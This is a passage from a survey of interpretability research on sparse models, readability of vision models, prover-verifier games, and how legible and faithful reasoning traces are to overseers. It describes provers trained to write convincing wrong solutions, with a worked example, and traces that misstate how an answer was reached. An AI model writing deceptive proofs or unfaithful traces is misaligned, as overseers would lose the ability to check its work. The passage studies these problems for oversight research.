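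Even in the best model, most nonzero weights still have no reliable rule for predicting when they matter. The share of understandable weights could be higher than this suggests, since the rules could check only a few neighbouring tokens and couldn't express meanings such as "refers to a person". But even a reliable rule doesn't explain what a weight contributes to the computation.

### Bridges to an existing model

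Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model as a readable stand-in for a dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with a bridge before each attention block and each MLP block (the blocks that contain the neurons). Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse. Both are linear, except that the encoder also sets all but its largest outputs to zero.

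Training penalises a bridge when its translation differs from the other model's actual activations. It also runs the input partway through one model, uses a bridge to translate the activations, and finishes the run in the other model. It then penalises any difference between the resulting prediction and the dense model's.

If the bridges work, an edit to a readable node in the sparse model should have the same effect in the dense model. Gao and colleagues tested this on two tasks, using a dense model with four layers:

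- **Quote marks.** They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote mark. In the sparse model, they calculated how the channel for quote type would change if the mark were single, then translated this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote mark rose steeply.
- **Colons.** In Python, "while True" needs a colon after it, but "return True" needs a new line. They gave the dense model code ending in "return True" and shifted a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than in the first test, and the researchers describe the edit as partial.

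The researchers picked both nodes by hand. The tests show that the bridges can find changes the dense model responds to, but not that the dense model uses the same circuits for the tasks.

As with an inspection head, this design lets the dense model keep its own representation for the task, but an overseer can see only the facts that the sparse model has the capacity to represent. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception.

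### Making only part of a model sparse

OpenAI's sparse models already contain one dense part, a table of how strongly each token predicts the next. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries. The table is easy to interpret despite its size, and it saves the sparse weights from having to memorise common pairs of tokens. (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe Drori's model as a hybrid too, with a sparse core and a dense output head, but Drori describes separate sparse and dense models that bridges connected during training.)

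*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts from a trained model and makes only its attention sparse. The resulting model predicted text as well as the original, and the circuits that explained most of its behaviour on the tested tasks were orders of magnitude smaller.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, left the weights dense and limited the activations. In each layer of their main model, only 8 of 8,192 neurons can be active at a time. Its neurons scored 0.87 on the automated interpretability test, compared with 0.67 for a dense model of the same width and 0.61 for a smaller dense model that predicted equally well. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as that smaller model. Among the sparse models, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times the width to predict equally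 well. These are five-layer models of children's stories, so the required increase in width may be different for larger models.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated a dense weight matrix W from an existing model by a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zero. Each unit between A and B connects to only a few inputs and a few outputs. They did this for single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. In GPT-2 small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, and then had to fine-tune the remaining nonzero values. Their circuits typically needed fewer connections than those from methods that train a separate sparse replacement, and their method used less than 1% as much data.

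Deleting weights from a trained model doesn't have the same effect as training it with mostly zero weights. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), circuits in a dense vision transformer used 7.3% of its attention heads and MLP units, and circuits in pruned versions used 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more.

### Circuits of ordinary neurons

An unmodified dense model may also be easier to read than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the output of each MLP block, where the neurons' contributions are mixed together. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with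 SAE features. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

They also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions out of 257 influential ones and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer in line with each group's supposed role. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron could usually make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

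This weakens the case for training an SAE to find circuits, since the neurons need no extra training and have no reconstruction error. It is weaker evidence against sparse training, because Gao and colleagues also used individual neurons as nodes in their dense models and still found circuits 16 times larger than in the sparse ones. The two teams used different models, tasks and search methods, so 200 neurons in Llama can't be compared directly with 12 nodes in a small model trained on Python. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A commenter on Drori's post suspects that deleting many neurons at once could produce misleading circuits here too, but hasn't tested this.

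## Are more capable vision models harder to read?

Gao and colleagues made their models readable on purpose, which took far more computation. Ordinary models might also become easier or harder to read on their own as they get better at their tasks. Researchers have tested this mainly on vision models, with conflicting results. In one study, more accurate models had less readable neurons. In another, more accurate models were easier to interpret. The most recent of the three found no link between accuracy and interpretability.

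### Matching pictures to a neuron

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could interpret 767 units from nine models. A unit was a neuron or a channel, which is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. For each unit, online workers saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new images activates it more. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No model was easier to read than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and more accurate models were no easier to read than less accurate ones.

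The 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the new images came from the extremes of each unit's activations. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme images for two of the models, scores fell sharply.

Nine models are too few to reveal a moderate trend, and human tests are expensive. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore replaced the workers with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look. Call the strongly and weakly activating examples E⁺ and E⁻, and the two new images q⁺ and q⁻. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between an image and a set of examples, the program's probability of a right answer is

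p = σ( α · { [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)] } ),

where σ turns any number into a probability and α sets how confident the program is. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of new images.

The score predicts human results well on this test. Its correlation with the results for single units was 0.80, and noise in those results limits any score's correlation to about 0.82. The researchers also used it to pick untested units that should be very easy or very hard for people, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

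They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The correlation between a model's average score and its ImageNet accuracy was −0.54, so accuracy accounts for about 29% of the variation. The averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and much of the difference between models came from a minority of units that scored near chance. The same trend appeared while a single ResNet-50 was training. Its score jumped to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data, then declined slowly as accuracy rose. ResNet-200's agreement with human similarity judgements also peaked early in training.

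### Accuracy after translation into concepts

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability*, found the opposite trend in 14 pretrained image models, but with a very different measure. They translated each model's final representation into scores for a library of concepts. One library for ImageNet had 4,751 words and phrases suggested by a language model. They set a share s of the weakest scores to zero, trained a linear classifier on the rest, and compared it with a linear classifier on the original representation. Their interpretability score averages the result over every value of s:

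IIS = ∫₀¹ (accuracy from concept scores at s) / (original accuracy) ds.

The score rose with accuracy on all four datasets, most clearly among models with the same design but different sizes. In one comparison, concept scores preserved 97.4% of the accuracy of ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, and 98.7% of the accuracy of ViT-L, which is larger and more accurate.

The test doesn't involve people reading the explanations. Even with half the scores set to zero, an ImageNet "explanation" contains more than 2,300 concepts. A representation that separates the classes widely might also keep its accuracy when projected onto thousands of meaningless directions. Mahinpei and colleagues similarly found that meaningless concepts described digit images well. The result is better evidence that accurate models hold class information in a form that a linear classifier can easily use.

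Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned models to raise a simplified version of the score, and ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.7% to 77.4%. They take this as a sign that interpretability and accuracy support each other. But the concept directions in this experiment were learned freely and had no names. Sparsity added little in a comparison of settings, where accuracy was 76.6% with no scores set to zero and 77.1% with a tenth set to zero.

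### Where does it fire, and what is it?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), first looked for a flaw in the picture-matching test. People can pass it by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating examples show corn and so does one of the two new images, they can infer that the other image is the right answer.

To measure this, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about it. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. In the 2023 study, people had scored higher for ResNet-50 (83%) than for ViT-B/32 (80%). Using the new scores as baselines, Colin and colleagues calculate that ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 is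 23 above, which reverses the ranking.

Whether the ranking reverses depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ViT-B/32 gained about 26 points over its baseline and ResNet-50 gained 23, but both gained roughly 57% of the points available to them (46 and 40, respectively). Either way, ResNet-50's lead disappears. The automated score may have the same flaw, because it also compares the new images with the weakly activating examples. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored well above chance on this measure.

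Colin and colleagues' own tests don't include a wrong answer that could be eliminated. They compared six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to each model's last layer. For each of 559 images, they selected the three features that mattered most to the model's classification.

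Participants saw a synthetic image that activates the feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps of where it fires in them. In one task, participants clicked where they thought the feature would fire in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in writing and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

To score a click, let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and m the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

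- 0.5 · p / m, if p is below m
- 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise.

The rescaling keeps small features from scoring higher just because they are small. Suppose one feature fires on half of an image and another on a twentieth of it, and a person clicks at random inside the correct area. On average, p is 75% for the large feature and 97.5% for the small one, but both clicks score 0.75 after rescaling.

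For the descriptions, one measure was how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. Another was plausibility, which is how well a description matches the parts of the photographs where the feature fires, as judged by a separate image-and-text model. The table also gives the ImageNet accuracies that Colin, Oliver and Serre report in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

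| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Click score (%) | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 78.2% | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 78.9% | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 84.0% | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 78.2% | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 80.0% | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Every foundation model was less readable than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. ViT-B still ranked first when the researchers rescored the clicks with another kind of heatmap, but ViT-S dropped below DINOv3 and CLIP. Testing features that matter for ImageNet categories may also favour models that learned from labelled categories.

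People were most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, although the model came last on both clicks and similarity of descriptions. Some earlier researchers had treated its features as a standard for interpretable representations. An overseer's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore a poor substitute for testing that understanding on new images.

Click scores correlated at −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, −0.54 with performance at outlining objects and 0.12 with performance at telling which parts of an image belong to the same object. None of these correlations is statistically significant, nor are the corresponding ones for the descriptions. Colin and colleagues conclude that readability and capability are largely independent.

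Six models are too few to support that conclusion, because a correlation of −0.48 is then compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.93 to 0.54. The −0.48 is also close to the −0.54 found across 835 models, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The results do show that high capability doesn't make a model readable, since DINOv2 has the highest accuracy and the lowest click score.

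### Units, readers and tasks

| Study | Unit | Reader | Task | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024 | Neurons and channels in nearly all layers | Image-similarity program | ImageNet classification | −0.54 |
| Shen and colleagues | Whole final representation, as concept scores | Linear classifier | Classification on four datasets | Positive |
| Colin and colleagues | Sparse-autoencoder features in the last layer | 377 people | Classification, outlining and grouping | None significant |

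The choice of unit matters because of superposition. If more accurate models pack more features into each neuron, their neurons become harder to read even if the features themselves do not. A good dictionary could then make the information readable again. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) had already found that superposition affects some networks more than others, so tests on neurons can hide differences between models. The 835-model result is therefore evidence about neurons and may not apply to features.

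Readability may also depend on the layer. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores a neuron by how similar the images that activate it most are, a measure that agreed well with people's judgements. In the second-to-last layer, neurons were clearer in a more extensively trained ResNet-50 than in an older, less accurate version. The older network used one mop-like feature for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, while the newer one had a separate feature for the dog. Longer training might make late layers more specific, and so more readable, even as average readability across all layers falls. In the 2023 human study, pretraining on very large datasets likewise seemed to make later layers more readable and earlier ones less so.

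The readability ranking of models can also depend on which automated score is used. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) fitted sparse autoencoders to three vision models and compared several readability scores. One measures the similarity of the images that activate a feature. Another, a description score, adapts the automated interpretability test for language models by replacing text with captions of image patches. On 100 ImageNet categories with a standard sparse autoencoder, the similarity score ranked a supervised vision transformer first and SigLIP last. The description score reversed this order.

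Both scores have some support from human tests. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), people comparing two features nearly always agreed with the similarity score when the features' scores were far apart. Chiaburu and colleagues checked the description score in a much smaller test, with two features and 14 images, and found a correlation of 0.62. A score can evidently agree with people about which features are clearer and still rank models unreliably.

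The evidence is strongest for a moderate decline in the readability of single neurons as ImageNet accuracy rises, although nobody has corrected the 835-model comparison for elimination. Shen and colleagues' result can also be true, because a representation can be easier for a classifier to use even when its neurons are harder for a person to read.

### Local features and broad categories

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties that do predict readability. The strongest was locality, meaning how far a feature's activation concentrates in a small part of the image. They measured it on a heatmap x with n pixels as

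H = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1).

H is 0 if every pixel has the same value and 1 if only one pixel is active. With four pixels, two of them equally active, it is 0.59. Across the six models, average locality correlated with click scores (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and the similarity of descriptions (0.82). People can point to or name a small active area, but with a diffuse feature they have to guess what the active areas have in common.

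Agreement with people's broad categories, measured with the odd-one-out choices from THINGS, also predicted readability, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.85. Agreement on finer differences between similar images did not, but the models barely differed on it, scoring between 83.5% and 87.8%.

These links are still tentative. Colin and colleagues compared 11 properties with three readability scores using only six models, so some strong correlations could be due to chance. The 2023 study had also found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how easy the unit was to read. That study compared individual neurons and included no pointing task, which may explain why the results differ.

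DINOv3 gives some further support for the role of locality. Its training encourages local features, and it matches DINOv2's accuracy and has a click score almost 9 points higher. DINOv2 is therefore below the trade-off frontier on these two measures.

*Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) compared DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on human similarity judgements. It used the same clicking task, with 119 participants.

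| Model | Click score | Agreement on similarity | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 71.2% | 86.8% | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 78.1% | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on human similarity | 86.8% | 95.5% | 77.0% |

Fine-tuning DINOv2 on judgements of fine differences between images made it much more readable but lowered its accuracy by 7 points. Agreement with such judgements had not predicted readability across the six models. Locality may explain the gain in readability, because the fine-tuned features covered smaller areas and depended less on the rest of the scene. The features also looked poorer, and Colin, Oliver and Serre suggest that the loss of context lowered the accuracy. Since they measured accuracy with a linear classifier, the results don't show whether fine-tuning discarded the missing information or re-encoded it. The accuracy loss also applies only to classification,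 and Sundaram and colleagues found that training on the same kind of judgements improved counting and depth estimation.

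## Written solutions: correct against easy to check

A language model that writes out its working produces a representation in ordinary words. People can read it without a probe or a dictionary of features, and the model uses it too, because each new token depends on the text so far. But text made of familiar words can still be very hard to follow.

### Training only for the right answer

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested how well people can check the solutions that models from the GPT-4 family write for school mathematics problems. They lightly fine-tuned a model on mathematical writing, including proofs by people, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a program that checked only the final answer.

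The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking would be most useful.

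Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether the unintelligible solutions still contained all the working. If the solutions did, a patient reader could in principle reconstruct it. If the model had come to do part of the working in its activations, no reader could recover those steps from the text.

### A game between provers and a verifier

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, which scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The prover's prompt gives it one of two roles. A helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover should write incorrect ones that do. The game aims at two properties:

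- Completeness: the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts all its solutions.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover trained to fool it.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that the game has an equilibrium of the right kind exactly when both properties hold. The proof assumes that the prover can learn to give any solution to any problem, so with real networks they looked only for an approximation. Training proceeds in rounds:

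1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The solutions come from the starting model and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns, on other problems, to earn a reward that combines the verifier's score with whether the answer suits its role.
3. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start the next round from their original weights.

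The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same prover's attempts at that problem. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, which the verifier scores at 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the average is 1. If the first is correct, its reward is its score minus the average, 1.5. If the second is incorrect, its reward is the negative of that difference, −0.5. The other two are below average, so each gets −1 whether or not it is correct. For the sneaky prover, the first two rewards change sign.

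An incorrect solution with a good score can therefore get a higher reward than a correct one with a poor score. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that puts correctness first, but with that reward the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two provers had settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

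The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. Training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. A large verifier may also solve the problems on its own, in which case the prover gains little from explaining its solutions clearly.

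### The legibility tax

As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. In one late example, two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet. A gallon costs $50 and covers up to 400 square feet. The sneaky prover gave 1,150 / 400 as 3.25, rounded up to 4 gallons and concluded that each flatmate pays $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need 3 gallons and pay $75 each.

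In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, again with 45 seconds for each. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly after later rounds of training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and the prover solved many more problems. This is notable because the training had used only a small model as the reader.

The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracies as 60% and 80% in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

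They warn that they may have overestimated it, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and the proof for the reader. The two roles also shared one set of weights, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but more readable.

The evidence that people also found the sneaky solutions harder to judge is weak. It comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could explain the trend.

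### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training a second to turn its working into a clear proof. Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver, Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to answer school mathematics problems correctly, and then froze it. They trained a translator from the same base model to read the problem and the solver's text and write a new solution with the same final answer.

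The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it writes a convincing solution with a wrong answer. It receives the true answer in this role, so that it knows what to avoid. The verifier is a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B. For each problem and role, the translator writes four versions, which earn rewards as follows:

- A version gets −2 if its answer doesn't suit the role. A faithful translation must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, and a sneaky one must be wrong.
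- A version also gets −2 if the verifier's score for it is no better than the average of the four.
- Any other version earns its lead over the average, measured in standard deviations.
- If the solver's answer was wrong, the faithful translator loses this amount instead of gaining it.

The last rule should discourage convincing proofs of wrong answers, but it does so only partly. None of four scores can be more than 1.73 standard deviations above their average, so an above-average score always loses less than the 2 points lost for a below-average one. The translator therefore does better with an above-average version than with a below-average one, even when the solver is wrong.

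Kim and Lee ran eight rounds and tested the models on 1,024 new problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained with the original game | 22.3% |

On these figures, the legibility tax almost disappears. But the design practically guarantees that the translator will be as accurate as the solver, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer. The translator repeated that answer on 99.8% of the test problems. Showing that the tax has gone would also require evidence that the translations are easy to check. Kim and Lee report that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but they ran no human study.

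The comparison with the single model also exaggerates the benefit. The translator can draw on a long solution written by the solver, while the single model had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of the tax they measured. A fairer baseline would let the single model reason privately before writing its solution. The single model also stopped after four rounds because its sneaky role could no longer match the scores of its helpful one. It lost 35 percentage points, compared with 20 in the OpenAI experiment, which used stronger models.

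One of their sample translations shows why a shorter solution isn't always easier to check. The problem is to find the total number of books a library lent over two days, given that it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the translator worked out 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and gave 168. After eight rounds, it listed 42 and 126 and gave 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky version from the same round listed the same two numbers but gave 126, so a reader has to supply the missing step to tell which answer is right. This is a single example and the step is easy, but on a harder problem a reader could be unable to fill a gap like this.

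Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. That is much weaker than matching what the solver computed, because the solver might guess an answer, or reach it by a method that works only by luck, and the translator could still write a sound proof of it. Such a proof may be all a reader needs to check a sum, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer. Unlike models that other researchers train to describe activations, the translator is given only the solver's text, so it can't report reasoning that the solver left out.

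### Keeping reasoning traces in one language

Reasoning models write a long text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them largely by rewarding correct answers, the kind of training that made the school mathematics solutions unreadable.

Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two such models. They trained the first, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and for marking off the reasoning from the answer. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the second, R1, they began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then added a language-consistency reward:

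(number of words in the target language) / (number of words in the trace).

The language consistency reward gives 0.9 to a trace of 1,000 words with 100 in the wrong language. To measure its effect, Guo and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without it. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. With it, consistency stayed stable, performance on mathematics was about the same, and performance on programming was slightly lower. However, the reward only measures the share of words in the right language, so a trace entirely in English can still be muddled.

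The results for the full-sized models are harder to interpret.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | After training with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (US mathematics contest) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
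| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

The readable examples lowered scores in mathematics and science, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Later training recovered all of the loss on AIME but only part of it on the olympiad and science questions. The stages also differ in training data and other rewards, so the table can't show how much of the remaining gap is due to readability.

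Other researchers have found that mixing languages can help a model. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model was significantly more accurate on 500 mathematics problems when it could switch freely between English and Chinese than when it had to stay in one language. *x1* (2026) also links mixing to larger gains on two sets of multilingual mathematics problems. When training made a model's response more mixed, the net gain in correct answers was 0.26% on one set and 0.85% on the other, compared with 0.21% and 0.11% when the response became less mixed. These differences are small, and they don't show that mixing caused the gains.

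The effect may be larger in languages that a model knows less well. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. On easy problems in Swahili, the model's reasoning was 89.9% consistent with the language of the question, and it got 4.5% of the answers right. On medium problems, consistency fell to 1.9% and accuracy rose to 35.7%. The same happened in Bengali and Telugu. The two levels contain different problems, so other causes are possible, but the model probably did better because it had switched to a language it reasons in more easily. Someone who reads only Swahili can't follow such a trace, but the switch doesn't discard the reasoning, so a translation would make it readable again.

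### Working that isn't in words

Some newer models do part of their reasoning outside the text. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, drafts a block of 256 tokens at once and revises the whole block, usually 12 to 16 times. Each revision starts from the previous draft and, for each position, a long list of numbers that people can't read directly.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, tested whether the model needs everything in those lists. Each list is an average of the codes for all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The researchers kept the information about the eight most probable tokens and flattened the rest. The model did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science benchmarks. It also did as well when they kept only tokens with a probability of at least 3%.

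Counting those tokens as readable reduces the longest stretch of computation without a readable state from 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4, to 1.1 times. Most tokens above the 3% threshold were guesses at the final text or something close to it. But many of the eight most probable tokens were uninterpretable, because when the model gives the top token a high probability, the other seven are fairly arbitrary.

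Readability did not measurably hurt performance here, but the result may not hold for other designs. Engels and colleagues note that DiffusionGemma's architecture pulls the lists towards the codes for actual tokens, and that heavy training on correct answers could make a future model's lists harder to read. Readable states also don't fully explain the process, since any token in the block can change at any revision and later tokens can influence earlier ones.

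### Which readers can follow a trace

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) rates reasoning traces on two scales from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the user could follow the text, and coverage measures whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Using two scales separates reasoning that is hard to read from reasoning that is missing. For example, a complete trace in the wrong language scores badly on legibility but can get full marks for coverage.

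Gemini 2.5 Pro rated traces from five models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum score for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Average coverage ranged from 95.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. Results were similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the rater. Some of the lower-scoring traces left out the final solution or most of the calculations.

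These scores suggest that training for correct answers doesn't have to make traces unreadable. However, the rater was a capable AI model, not a person with limited time. Emmons and colleagues also scored only traces that led to correct answers, so that they wouldn't mistake a model's confusion for illegibility. This left out the traces that led to wrong answers, which are the ones an overseer most needs to read.

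Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used weaker models as readers. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They gave the beginning of a trace to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, which tried to finish the problem. The trace's score is the small models' average accuracy as they are given longer portions of it, so the score is high if each step helps a weak reader.

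GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81% correct, but its traces ranked eleventh for usefulness to the weak readers. Emmons and colleagues' rater had given the same model 99.7% for legibility. Evidently, a trace can be easy for a strong reader to follow and still skip steps that a weaker reader needs.

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness and conclude that the most accurate models write some of the least useful traces. Their ranking gives this only limited support. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate models after the two GPT-OSS models, ranked first and third for usefulness. Ranking the 12 models by overall accuracy and overall usefulness gives a correlation of only about −0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Trace length correlated more strongly with usefulness (0.68), since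 longer traces leave out less.

The more useful a model's traces were to a weak reader, the better weak models could check its mathematics. When Phi-3-Mini judged whether traces were correct, its error warnings were more often right for models with more useful traces, with a correlation of about 0.9. On graduate-level science, the correlation disappeared after correcting for length. The small models probably lack the facts to check those answers, however clear the trace is.

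### Summaries in place of the trace

Many people who use reasoning models never see the trace. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because the developers' interfaces return only summaries. Like Kim and Lee's translation, a summary gives the reader a separate text, so the model can reason in whatever way works best. But a summary discards most of the trace, and users can't recover what it leaves out, though the developer can.

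Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared reasoning traces with summaries in a study of 100 people. The questions were about which of several facts about a person overlapped in time. Each participant saw five examples of one kind of text: R1's raw traces, summaries of under 100 words by GPT-4o-mini, explanations by the same model, or short traces that a program built from the relevant facts. The ratings are out of 5.

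| Statement or question | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Bhambri and colleagues also fine-tuned four small models on each kind of text. R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, although people found them the hardest to read. The researchers conclude that developers should use traces only to improve performance, and should produce explanations for people separately. The experiment supports this for training other models, but it doesn't show that R1 itself would do worse if its reasoning were easier to read.

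The ratings also measure impressions, since nobody tested whether participants could spot a mistake. Readers can easily mistake a short, tidy text for a complete one. Participants rated the summaries much better than the full traces for having no missing steps, even though a summary has to leave steps out.

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a longer account of this work, Bhambri and colleagues also checked whether a model's trace agreed with its answer. They trained small models on correct answers paired with traces that a program had deliberately made wrong. One question was where a man had worked while also employed at a certain university. The model's trace identified a job at an air force college from six years earlier, but its answer, a museum in Armenia, was correct. The trace is short and easy to read, but anyone who relied on it would be wrong about where the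 answer came from.

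## Models trained to describe another model's activations

A reasoning trace contains only what the model writes down, so some researchers train a second model to describe the first model's activations in words. This doesn't change the first model, so it loses no task performance. Models trained to give these descriptions are the most developed inspection heads so far.

### A round trip through text

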